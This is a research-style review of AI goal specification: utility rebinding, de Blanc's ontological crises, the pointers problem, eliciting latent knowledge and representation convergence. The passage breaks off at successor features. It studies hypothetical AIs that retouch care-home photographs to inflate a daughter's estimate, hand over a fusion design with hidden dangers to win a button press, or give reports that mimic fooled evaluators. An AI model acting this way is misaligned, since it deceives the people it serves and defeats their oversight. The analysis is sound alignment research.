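The designers want an agent that learns about nuclei, concludes that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and goes on making diamonds. Arbital calls this the utility rebinding problem, where rebinding means reattaching a goal to the right things after the agent's ontology has changed. Arbital offers no formula for doing this. Soares cites a preliminary study of how to translate goals between ontologies, but also regards the problem as open.

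Rebinding can require a value judgement. Someone who cares about people may think of a mind as a single thing until they learn that minds have parts. Chimpanzees share many of these parts with humans, including some capacity for planning and empathy, but they have smaller frontal cortexes and no comparable language. Whether chimpanzees count as "people" for this person depends on which parts the person cares about, and the person's old concept may not specify that. Yudkowsky's diamond definition avoids this difficulty for carbon-14 only because he already knew about neutrons when he wrote it.

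### What diamonds are, and where the model keeps them

The designers might not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, which Arbital calls the problem of unknown substrate. Or they might know what diamonds are but not how the agent's model represents them, which is the problem of unknown representation.

AIXI-atomic fails because its designers are wrong about the physics of carbon, even though they know exactly where to find carbon in its hypotheses. With ordinary AIXI, even someone who knew physics completely still wouldn't know which symbols in a program stand for diamonds.

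Using modern physics in place of atoms would avoid the particular mistake in the example. But physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and might still discover something more fundamental. Arbital advises avoiding designs that depend on having the final theory of physics, or at least flagging the dependence prominently.

A realistic agent would probably run into a representation problem much sooner. Suppose its designers find the part of its model that lists the atoms in each crystal, and attach the goal to that list. The agent then saves memory by storing a large crystal as a material, a shape and a number of defects. It has learned no new physics, but its model no longer lists the crystal's atoms, so the scoring rule has nothing to count.

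*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that the term "ontology identification" covers many problems of varying difficulty. One group concerns granularity, where a model becomes more or less detailed. The crystal case seems to belong there, and it is much less alarming than AIXI-atomic because the designers could presumably write a rule for converting shapes back into numbers of atoms.

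### Proposed remedies

Arbital suggests restricting the agent to hypotheses that people can read, without restricting what those hypotheses can explain. For instance, each hypothesis might have to be a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of variables that influence one another over time. These networks are very general, but unlike arbitrary programs they have causes and effects that a scoring rule can refer to. Ideally, the network that best explained the agent's observations would already contain a natural category for diamond, and the designers would know how to search its categories. But the best network might simulate some other, unreadable program, and the designers would again have a hypothesis they couldn't read.

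Even if the agent's model is readable, someone has to identify which category in it corresponds to diamond. They could search for things that consist of six each of three kinds of particle and bond to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The agent could repeat the search whenever its model changed, so nobody would need to know in advance how to locate diamond in each new model. But this requires guessing how a future model will describe carbon. A search for six protons would find nothing if the model replaced protons with something more basic.

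Alternatively, the agent could look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This avoids having to describe diamonds, but a picture has many causes, including the light that reached the camera and the geological processes that formed the stone. Christiano pointed out that a distant superintelligence could also simulate many copies of the agent, leaving the agent unable to tell whether it was one of them. If the agent took this possibility seriously, it might conclude that the most likely cause of its diamond pictures was whatever the superintelligence had chosen, and adopt that as its goal.

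People seem to cope with changes in physical theory partly by thinking at several levels. An engineer thinks about an aeroplane's wings when working on its aerodynamics and about atoms when working on its paint. If an agent had such a multi-level map, its goal could refer to diamond at the upper level, and a discovery about nuclei would change only the lower levels. That might suggest how to rebind the goal. But Arbital reported that no formal proposal was known for combining probability theory with such maps, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

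Arbital proposes that the agent ask its programmers which category they meant when several fit. The agent would first have to find the programmers in its model. If it had identified them as objects made of fundamental carbon, it might lose track of them when it lost track of diamonds, which is when it would most need to ask.

### Christiano's objection

In the comments on the Arbital page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that these difficulties come from hard-coding the definition. Because diamond seems so simple, people are tempted to write down a model of the world and specify which part of it is diamond. He thinks everyone agrees that this approach is a dead end for human values, and that it is almost as obviously one for diamonds.

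A more plausible agent would start out knowing nothing about its world and learn what "diamond" or "programmer" means from its perceptions. The process that taught it these words could teach them again under a new theory of physics. Christiano thinks the agent probably wouldn't need to relearn them, because its beliefs about what they refer to would change along with its other beliefs and help it interpret the new physics.

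The history of chemistry seems to support him. As with Kripke's gold, chemists could still identify diamonds after they learned that atoms have parts, because they had never defined diamond as an arrangement of indivisible objects.

Six months later Christiano wrote that the objection still seemed serious to him, and that Bostrom had apparently reached it independently. He added that when he pressed researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published Soares's work, they fell back on a subtler justification that he had never seen in print.

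Christiano's objection makes AIXI-atomic a poor guide to how a real agent would behave. It has less force against the problem of teaching "diamond" with pictures. An agent that learns the concept from labelled images might learn to track its teacher's verdicts instead of diamonds, as in the example of the assayer and the gold, and a second lesson of the same kind wouldn't correct that. An agent could also learn the concept perfectly and never use it in its choices. Christiano grants that getting agents to care about things in the outside world is a real problem, though he finds ontology identification a strange way to describe it. Thought experiments about AIXI can't settle whether training could produce an agent that values diamonds.

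Whether or not the objection holds, the example describes people failing to specify a goal, and gives no reason to think the agent couldn't achieve it. If someone could decode AIXI's best program well enough to write $D$, the search that maximizes reward would maximize diamond instead. Even AIXI-atomic has the information it needs, because its hypothesis about the enormous computer includes a simulation of our universe. A rule that counted simulated nuclei with six protons and the bonds between them would direct it to the right diamonds. The colour sorter's engineer could find no such rule for magnets. AIXI avoids that limit by considering every computable explanation of its inputs, which no trained system can do.

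## What happens to a goal when the agent replaces its picture of the world?

AIXI-atomic never gave up its belief in indivisible atoms, which is why it ended up caring about diamonds outside an imaginary computer. Another kind of agent might replace its old model with a better one. Its goal may then refer to things the new model doesn't contain, and it can't plan until it has settled what the goal now means. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. In the paper's example, an agent that learned classical physics wants to keep a region at a certain temperature. If it defines temperature by the movement of atoms and then switches to a quantum model that may not contain atoms, its definition no longer applies to anything.

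A change in worldview can disrupt people's goals too. *Ontological Crisis*, an entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the goals that depended on it. But some goals survive, since hardly anyone stops caring about their friends after learning that friends are made of atoms.

### Translating a goal from one model to another

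De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. On each turn the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. The new state depends on the action and the previous state, with probabilities given by a table $T^x$ for each action $x$. The reading depends only on the current state, with probabilities given by a table $A$. The available actions and readings stay the same when the agent replaces its model.

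Let $O_0$ be the old model and $O_1$ the new one. The programmers wrote a utility function $U$ for the states of $O_0$. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The new utility of a state $s$ is then an average of old utilities:

$$U'(s)=\sum_{o}\phi(o\mid s)\,U(o)$$

If $\phi$ treats a new state as 70% one old state, worth 10, and 30% another, worth 0, the new state is worth 7.

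To choose $\phi$, he adds a second map $\psi$ that goes from old states to new ones. (He writes it as $\phi^{-1}$, though it needn't be a true inverse.) Each model should be able to stand in for the other. Take a state of the new model, translate it into the old one, predict there what an action would do, and translate the result back. This should come as close as possible to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about sensor readings. The maps minimise the total mismatch:

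$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

The sensor terms follow his verbal description because the printed formula has extra factors that don't fit the sizes of the tables. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard penalty for using one probability distribution in place of another, summed over all the states. When one outcome is certain and the substitute distribution gave it probability $q$, the penalty is $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, which is 1 bit for $q = 1/2$ and 2 bits for $q = 1/4$.

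The utility function doesn't appear in this quantity. De Blanc's procedure picks the map that best preserves predictions, then uses it to translate the goal, whatever the result.

### The corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four cells have utilities 0, 0, 0 and 1. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

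A simple hill-climbing program, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements, got stuck at several different solutions. The best of ten runs gave this $\phi$:

| New cell | Old cell it translates into |
|---|---|
| First (left end) | First |
| Second | Second |
| Third (middle) | Second with probability 0.503, third with probability 0.496 |
| Fourth | Third |
| Fifth (right end) | Fourth |

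The map matches each new end to the corresponding old end and splits the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells. The translated goal gives the right end a value of 1 and everything else a value of 0, as most people would expect.

The fit is rougher than that result suggests. De Blanc notes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is roughly true of the old model's cells, where the two middle ones return to themselves about 85% of the time, but the new model's middle cell returns to itself only 28% of the time. Predicting a move to the right from that cell by way of the old model gives a 36% chance of reaching the fourth cell and about a 50% chance of reaching the fifth. The move actually always reaches the fourth cell, so this prediction has an error of about 1.5 bits.

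None of this affects a goal about the right end. But if the agent had wanted to stand in the second of its four cells, the same map would make the second new cell worth 1 and the middle one worth 0.503. The 0.503 reflects how well the two corridors predict each other, and is unrelated to why anyone wanted the agent in that cell.

### When the two models don't line up

The translation is easiest when the new model refines the old one, so that every new state is a more detailed version of exactly one old state. If each of the four cells turns out to have a sunny side and a shady side, the obvious map treats both sides of a cell the same. Both sides of the last cell are then worth 1, and the agent can still reach them just as well as before.

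Even here, using the map assumes that the new detail doesn't matter, and one critic of de Blanc's method pointed out that this can be wrong. Suppose the agent wants to get as far right as possible and scores its four cells from 1 to 4, then learns that each cell is ten steps long. If the map assigns each step the value of its cell, all ten steps in the last cell are worth 4, so the agent stops as soon as it enters that cell. A smoother utility function would keep it moving right. The critic suggested giving the agent a prior over utility functions, perhaps favouring smooth or simple ones, but somebody would have to choose that prior.

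If the new model is coarser, the agent loses some of its ability to pursue its goal. Suppose it now distinguishes only the left and right halves of the corridor. A natural map treats the right half as an even mix of the last two old cells, which makes it worth 0.5. The agent will go to the right half, but it can no longer aim for the end. The engineer in the earlier test, who can rewire how a system chooses but can't change its features, could not fix this.

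The procedure has no good answer when the old goal has no counterpart in the new picture and the programmers never said what they wanted in that case. Suppose the corridor turns out to be a ring of four identical cells, and the readings that seemed to show its ends were noise, equally likely in every cell. Rotating any map by one cell gives another map with the same penalty, because the ring is symmetric. So either all four cells get the same utility and no position is better than another, or several equally good maps favour different cells and the search's random starting point determines which map is chosen.

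De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, says it would take too much computation for large models, and leaves continuous models and changes of sensors to others. A reader in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a LessWrong discussion from 2011, thought it premature to look for specific algorithms while so many hard philosophical questions were open. Another asked why he had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetrical. Swapping the two models along with their maps leaves the total penalty unchanged, so the penalty does treat them alike. But it gives every action equal weight, so an agent with two identical "left" buttons would count errors about moving left twice, and might end up with a different translation of the same goal.

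### Agents that never switch

One reply to this line of research is that such a crisis cannot happen to an agent whose designers wrote its prior (its initial probabilities) and its utility function in a single ontology. The agent can never abandon that ontology because it has no hypotheses outside it. If it meets surprising evidence, it will either become more and more confused or, if its prior is flexible enough, model the new physics in terms of the old ontology. Its utility function still applies in both cases, though perhaps no longer to what the designers had in mind.

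The corridor example shows both outcomes. Suppose the agent can consider only four-cell corridors in which a move sometimes fails. Crossing from end to end should take three moves, but it always takes four. The agent's best explanation is that a quarter of moves fail at random, which gives a crossing of exactly four moves a probability of about 32%. Ten such crossings in a row would then happen only about once in 100,000 tries. With no better hypothesis, the agent stays puzzled. A more flexible agent might decide that the second cell contains a hidden catch that blocks one move per crossing. This hypothesis describes a five-cell corridor in four-cell terms. The agent's goal still refers to the right end, and it still gets there. AIXI-atomic did the same thing with quantum physics, but its goal ended up referring to the wrong universe.

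Systems that learn their ontology are different because they can discard old categories. If a designer attached a fixed formula to particular learned features, retraining could remove those features and leave the formula with nothing to score, much as in de Blanc's paper. If the system also learned what its goal refers to, the reference could shift along with its other beliefs, as Christiano suggested for "diamond". Similarly, according to the reply above, an agent's values will very probably keep generalising through a change of ontology if they generalise well to ordinary new situations. That seems plausible for diamonds, but it is a conjecture about systems nobody had built. One worry raised on LessWrong is that a change of ontology could go unnoticed until something went wrong. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor has also used ontological change to argue against strong orthogonality.

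### Redrawing a category can settle a question of value

When a new model breaks something into parts, the old category may not determine which combinations of those parts belong in it. In the fairly mild case of carbon-14, we could learn all the facts from chemistry and still not know whether a diamond maximizer should count it toward its goal.

Learning new physics can change the best way to achieve a goal without changing the goal. Carbon-14 decays into nitrogen with a half-life of about 5,730 years, so an agent that scores diamond by how long it lasts has a reason to prefer carbon-12 even if it counts both as carbon. Whether a carbon-14 atom counts as carbon before it decays, however, is part of the goal itself.

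Much more is at stake when the goal concerns people. Arbital treats the question of whether chimpanzees count as people as the same problem. An agent that had valued people as indivisible minds could redefine a person as anything that plans and feels empathy, or it could also require language with a recursive grammar. Both definitions include every adult the agent has talked to, but a policy that rescues fifty chimpanzees may save fifty people under the first and none under the second. The second would also exclude human infants, and the agent's designers might not notice until it acted on that definition.

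De Blanc's procedure would settle this by resemblance. If chimpanzees behaved partly like the old model's people and partly like its animals, $\phi$ might count each one as 0.4 of a person. That number would depend on how well the old categories predict what chimpanzees do, and someone who cares about suffering might reasonably think predictability is irrelevant to how much a chimpanzee should count. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, a philosophy paper that draws on work in reinforcement learning, argues more generally that an agent's values lie both in how it divides up the possible states and in the rewards it attaches to them. If that's right, a change of categories can never be guaranteed to leave values unchanged.

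Arbital suggests separating clear cases from doubtful ones. An agent might first work out how to reattach its goal to carbon-12, then identify doubtful cases like carbon-14 and ask about them. This seems sensible, although the agent still has to recognise which cases are doubtful.

### Does later work remove the arbitrariness?

Economists have a theory of how a rational person should respond to possibilities they had never considered. As *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) explains, reverse Bayesianism keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities fixed. Someone who gave two outcomes 60% and 40%, then discovers a third and gives it 10%, should now give the first two 54% and 36%. For preferences, one of the theory's key axioms is that attitudes to risk don't change as awareness grows, according to *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025). Old preferences therefore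 stay stable by assumption, and the axiom doesn't determine what a newly discovered outcome is worth.

Demski (2025), in *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, asks what an agent should learn from a simplified model it knows is wrong, such as the picture of electrons orbiting a nucleus like planets. An agent that treated the model's claims as certain would copy its mistakes. He proposes softer updates, which might move the odds of a claim from 2:1 to 4:1, and a cap on the model's total influence. An agent could treat a crude statement of human values the same way. Demski doesn't claim to have solved the problem, and the cap reflects someone's estimate of how much evidence the model provides.

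The strongest result concerns concepts, and it does remove the arbitrariness for some goals. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study latent variables, which are things a model posits but doesn't observe directly. They ask when one agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of whatever latent variables another agent uses. Temperature is a good example. Take two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium:

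- Once the temperature is known, the details of one region reveal nothing more about the other.
- Either region alone is enough to work out the temperature, at least very nearly.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Suppose another agent makes the same predictions about the two regions, and its own latent variables fully explain the connection between the regions. Those variables must then determine everything the regions have in common, including the temperature, since it can be read off either region. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents are guaranteed to be determined in this way.

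The theorem is not about utility functions, but a short argument extends it to them. If a goal depends only on the temperature, and the new model's variables determine the temperature, then they also determine how well the goal is met. De Blanc's agent could therefore keep its goal after switching to quantum physics, if both theories agree about the gas. It would still have to find the function that recovers temperature from the new variables, since the theorem proves only that one exists.

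Many goals won't qualify, because natural latents don't always exist and a new model may differ from the old one on the observations that matter. The two corridor models, for instance, give different numbers of moves for a crossing. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* describes a more general theory by Sam Eisenstat that covers concepts with internal structure, such as clusters within larger groups. Under ideal conditions, two models must agree on each concept taken together with the broader concepts above it. When the conditions hold only roughly, information can leak between neighbouring concepts and the guarantee weakens.

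The carbon-14 problem also returns when translation is only approximate. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, knowing a coin's bias leaves about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails will win a batch of 1,000 flips, which is close enough for most purposes. But only about one carbon atom in a trillion is carbon-14, so a definition of carbon that includes it and one that leaves it out differ by roughly 0.00000000004 bits. A translation accurate to a millionth of a bit could therefore either include or exclude carbon-14, and the difference matters to a buyer who wants a diamond with no radioactivity.

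## Can a goal in human concepts be given to a system that models the world differently?

De Blanc's agent had to carry its own goal from an old model to a new one. When a person gives a goal to an AI, one model is the person's and the other is the AI's, and both stay in use. John Wentworth calls the resulting difficulty the pointers problem. People's goals are stated in terms of variables in their own models, even though the goals seem to them to point at things in the world, such as trees or a friend's happiness. An AI may have no matching variables, or nobody may know which ones they are.

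### Goals that depend on things nobody observes

Wentworth treats the person as an ideal decision-maker. Her model is a network of variables $X$ linked by cause and effect, and her utility function $u(X)$ scores every way those variables could turn out. She chooses the action

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\left[u(X)\mid do(A=a)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over everything she considers possible, and $do(A=a)$ means that she sets the action herself, so that only its consequences count. An AI that wants to help her should choose its own actions to maximize the same quantity. But both $u$ and the average are defined only inside her model.

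Most of the variables a person cares about are latent. For example, she infers people and trees from the light that reaches her eyes. One of the three difficulties Wentworth lists is that her variables may match nothing in the AI's model, or nothing in the world, as with a ghost in a factory.

A person may also never compute some of the quantities her goals depend on. She can want a stranger in Mumbai to be happy without ever thinking about that stranger. Wentworth compares her model of the world to a program that can generate an endless list but computes each entry only when it is needed. She can still make decisions, because they only require comparing options. If her utility is a sum with one term per person, and an action affects only the seventh person, she only needs to compare values of $u_7$. Her brain may therefore contain no total utility for an AI to read.

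Finally, her observations may not determine the answer. She may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, and never find out whether this is true.

The last difficulty matters most when an AI optimizes a person's estimate of something instead of the thing itself. Suppose a care home sends a woman a weekly photograph of her mother, who lives there. The daughter thinks there is a 50% chance that her mother is well. She expects a cheerful photograph 90% of the time if her mother is well and 20% of the time if she isn't. A cheerful photograph raises her estimate to $0.45/0.55$, or about 82%, and a gloomy one lowers it to 11%.

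An AI can spend her money on better nursing, which raises the real chance that her mother is well to 80%, or on retouching the photographs so they always look cheerful. If the daughter doesn't know what the AI did, the results are:

| AI's action | Chance the mother is well | Daughter's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Better nursing | 80% | 65% |
| Retouched photographs | 50% | 82% |

An AI that maximizes her estimate will retouch the photographs, and one that maximizes her mother's health will pay for nursing.

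Telling the daughter about the plan fixes this case, since her estimates become 80% and 50%. Wentworth considers this remedy, in which people rank the AI's actions instead of pictures of the results. It would work for an ideal reasoner who had an accurate model and unlimited time, and who knew where each action belonged in that model. Anyone can understand "retouch the photographs", but the daughter's model may have no place for a plan that depends on unfamiliar chemistry.

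Could the AI learn what she wants by watching her choices? Let $z$ stand for the latent variables and $o$ for everything she observes. Wentworth points out that averaging over $z$ gives a new utility function that depends only on observations and actions:

$$u'(o,a)=\sum_z P(z\mid o,do(a))\,u(o,a,z)$$

Maximizing the average of $u'$ leads to the same choices as maximizing the average of $u$. In the example, $u'$ is 0.82 for an ordinary cheerful photograph, 0.11 for a gloomy one, and 0.5 for one that the daughter had someone retouch. A woman who cared only about photographs, and scored them this way, would behave exactly like one who loved her mother. If the AI has watched only weeks with ordinary photographs, it also has no evidence that retouched ones are worth less.

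### Translate the goal, or trust the AI's version of it?

Abram Demski, whose writing on "pointers" gave Wentworth the name, distinguished the mismatch between ontologies from several problems that would remain even if an AI had every human concept. These problems include that people don't have the processing power to judge a whole world by their own values, that many utility functions fit the same behaviour, and that an AI might change what people want into something easier to satisfy.

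His example of a mismatch is depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes many symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI models all the symptoms and their links but has no variable for depression itself, and people still want it to get rid of depression. Aiming to convince people that they are cured would be a mistake, and falling back on the cruder human model would be wasteful.

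Wentworth would look for the best translation between the person's model of the world and the AI's. Demski thinks this is close but not quite right, because a good translation may not exist and the person has no particular reason to want one. She wants the AI's estimates to track the truth, as far as she can judge. Demski imagines talking to a psychiatrist who also has a doctorate in psychology and a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression. Most people would trust this expert's judgement of who is depressed over their own, even without understanding the theory. On this view, an AI could use any concepts, as long as people had good reason to believe its estimates were correlated with what they cared about. If the AI aimed instead for estimates that agreed with theirs, it could succeed by fooling them.

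Demski also argues that giving the AI a person's utility function is not enough, because she may reasonably distrust the AI's beliefs. If it believes the moon is made of cheese, a perfect copy of her goals won't improve its plans for the moon. He wants the AI to start from the beliefs she would endorse after reflection, as well as her goals. Wentworth agrees that some of this philosophical work is necessary, but expects that a general method could match most variables between models and report an error when it found no match. They disagree mainly about how often that error would occur and whether people could decide anything in advance about how to respond to it.

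### Having a concept and pointing to it

One critic thought the problem was less serious, because a very capable AI would understand English, so people could find the right variable in its model by describing what they mean.

Wentworth replied with the example of an AI trained to maximize how often someone presses a button. The person promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The AI may fully understand what she wants and still give her a design with dangerous side effects that she won't notice until after she has pressed the button. Its model contains a variable for "the generator she has in mind", but its training never referred to that variable. The sorter that logs magnets but picks red objects has the same problem. The engineer could fix the sorter with one wire, but in a neural network she would first have to find which parts to connect.

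The critic then suggested calling this a motivation problem. If an alien had learned exactly what people mean by happiness but didn't care about it, nobody would say the alien had trouble with reference. This seems fair as a point about terminology, and Wentworth partly accepts it. He limits the pointers problem to writing a specification that picks out the right thing, and excludes getting an AI to follow it. But training specifies a goal through examples and rewards, which can fit the wrong variable just as well as the right one.

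Language models have strengthened the critic's case about understanding. If you ask a robot run by a language model to pass the butter, it will usually reach for the butter on the table, even though no one has defined butter for it. This is good evidence that such systems have many everyday human concepts, as expected, since they learned from human writing. It is weaker evidence about questions whose answers people can't check.

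### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano and colleagues made that kind of question into a research problem called eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, a model that predicts camera images may contain information about tampering that the images don't show. Developers could train a reporter, an extra component that reads the model's internal activity and answers questions in ordinary language. The Alignment Research Center, which published their work, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and noted how close this is to ontology identification.

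Two very different reporters could pass the same training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) defines a "direct translator" as one that reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator" as one that reports what a human judge would infer from the limited evidence available.

Suppose developers train a reporter on 1,000 of the care home's photographs, and doctors have confirmed whether the resident in each one was well. If none of the photographs misled anyone, the translator and the simulator both answer all 1,000 questions correctly. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training then provides no reason to end up with one rather than the other. Their answers differ only later, when the reporter is given a retouched photograph and the simulator answers that the resident is well.

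Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse because training then favours the simulator. If retouched photographs fooled the labellers in 10 of the 1,000 cases, a translator would score 990 and a simulator 1,000.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove general versions of both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an agent honest if it gives the most probable answer according to its own model, and robustly capable if it acts optimally under every change to its environment. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent will imitate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor any robustly capable agent over another may produce one that imitates the evaluator.

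The second theorem depends heavily on that indifference. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, so one of them might favour translation, or developers might find a way to reward it by inspecting the network. The theorem shows only that correct feedback on behaviour is not enough without such help.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the AI use the same set of variables. In their setting, both have the concept and agree on its name, yet training can still produce answers that track something else. They leave open the harder case, where the AI's model lacks the variable, and ask what it would mean for the AI to answer honestly about it.

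*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes to train a model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality, tell it which quality to expect, and then, when the model is used, ask for the judgement of an ideal evaluator. The model must therefore extrapolate from the differences it has learned between careful and careless evaluators. No training example comes from an evaluator who is never fooled, so "ideal" could come to mean "as good as the best evaluator in training".

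### The natural abstraction hypothesis

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, minds that learn about the same world tend to form the same concepts. If so, much of the mismatch between human concepts and a system's concepts would disappear without anyone having to fix it. Wentworth uses trees as an example. Examining one tree reveals a lot about others, no matter who examines it, so an alien that wanted to make good predictions on Earth would have a reason to form the concept of a tree.

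Wentworth and Lorell connect this to natural latents such as the temperature of a gas. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for everything two parts of the world have in common, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to store it. It is also the largest summary that can be recovered from either part alone, so a system that must handle missing or faulty inputs has a reason to track it, just as someone can tell a bicycle's colour from any small patch of a photograph. They offer these as intuitive reasons to expect convergence; the theorem covers only what follows once two models make the same predictions. They also mention that babies learn new words from a few examples, which suggests that a child has picked out the likely meanings before hearing the word.

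If the hypothesis were true of the concepts in human goals, an AI's model would usually contain matching concepts. Wentworth thinks this would make the pointers problem solvable in practice, with relatively few failures. People would still need to find which part of the network held the match, and a reporter could still imitate its judges, since "what a human would believe" might be a natural concept too.

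### Do trained networks converge?

The most widely studied evidence concerns a related idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations grow more alike, even if one network learns from images and another from text.

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, and two inputs are neighbours if their lists are similar. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair $i$, they found the $k=10$ images nearest to the image in a vision model and the 10 captions nearest to the caption in a language model, then counted how many of the same pairs appeared in both sets:

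$$s_i=\frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

The average of these scores is 1 if the models' neighbours all match and about 0.01 if they match only by chance. More capable language models tended to score higher when compared with vision models.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that this result is much weaker than it looks. With the original 1,024 pairs, one vision model and one language model scored 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. When the pool of possible neighbours grew to 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in similarly large collections.

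With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, both models may match one car with another because nothing closer is available. With millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Agreement stays steady if $k$, the number of neighbors compared, grows with the collection to cover the nearest 1%. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

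Their results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in labelled categories, are a little more mixed. Across the whole collection, vision and language models agreed on how similar the pictures were only 51–58% as much as vision models agreed with each other. Within single categories, the figure was 77–85%, so the models do share some of the finer detail.

Another criticism is that the measures can make larger networks seem more alike for purely statistical reasons, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Wider networks have higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks have more layers, so reporting the best-matching pair of layers allows more chances of a lucky match. To correct for this, they shuffled the image-text pairs many times to estimate the scores expected by chance, then applied the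 correction to 204 combinations of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's capability and its overall similarity to vision models, measured by a standard score called CKA, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

Gröger and colleagues therefore think networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the overall layout. Koepke and colleagues answer that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, so this "local" agreement is agreement about broad categories.

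Researchers also disagree about whether the trend has continued. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, when capability was measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning, agreement with vision levelled off among recent models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the strength of the trend depends heavily on the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement and scores on a general knowledge test was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed ones written by people. It was still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Scores on mathematical problems did not correlate significantly with agreement. Agreement between vision and language reached about 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between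 models of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours out of 1,024, so their results support a continuing trend in broad categories but don't answer the objection about details.

Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random parameters scored 0.864 on CKA similarity, while trained ones scored only 0.612. This is a reason not to treat high scores as evidence of shared concepts, though CKA is one of the measures Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated. More encouragingly, *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that the agreement between vision and language models reflects subtle distinctions that people also make.

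### Carrying a concept from one network to another

Similar representations would be more useful for giving an AI a goal if people could use them to locate a concept. Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested something close to this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they calculated the direction in a network's internal activity that most increases the network's tendency to produce that word. They then used some of the words to fit a single rotation from one network's directions to another's, and tested it on the remaining words.

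In one test, researchers took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a language model that had only processed text. They rotated it into a model that answers questions about images and added it to the internal activity produced by a photograph of a dog. The second model then answered that the photograph showed an elephant. This worked 87% of the time across many such swaps and four source models. When the researchers applied the swap to only one half of a picture of two dogs, the answer changed only for that half in 92% of tests.

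This is better evidence than a similarity score because the transferred direction changed what the second network did. It also suggests a way to pick out a concept in another model. The rotation for this test used 1,446 words that both models shared, and it then located concepts that nobody had matched by hand.

But the image model had learned from pictures paired with text, so Murphy and Brostow also tried 19 vision networks that had learned only to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Directions still carried over both ways, but with only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving network's own direction. About two thirds of that effect also went to closely related categories. These networks never processed text, but people had chosen the categories they learned. Vision networks trained without human labels showed no clear match of this kind, even though their representations did resemble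 those of language models.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks that learned from human writing, captions, labels or photographs. It supports the view that such networks will have broad human concepts, but we can infer little from it about a system that learned mostly from its own experience. Broad concepts may also be too coarse for some goals. Almost any system will represent a resident who is well and one who merely looks well in a photograph similarly, and the daughter's goal depends on telling them apart.

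## How much is lost when a reward cannot be written in the learned features?

There is a formula for how badly one family of agents will do when their features are too coarse for a goal. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect as much reward as possible, and it usually trains on the same reward it will later pursue. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, it trains without that reward and learns only what its actions lead to. It is then given a reward and has to act well immediately. Because the agent learned its features before it saw the reward, the reward may depend on something they leave out.

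*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) rules out retraining and planning once the agent is given a reward, because either could produce a behaviour that the agent's learned representation doesn't already contain. The agent can therefore only choose among behaviours it already has.

### Successor features

Let $\phi_1(s),\dots,\phi_d(s)$ be the $d$ features that the agent computes for a state $s$, and suppose the reward is a weighted sum of them:

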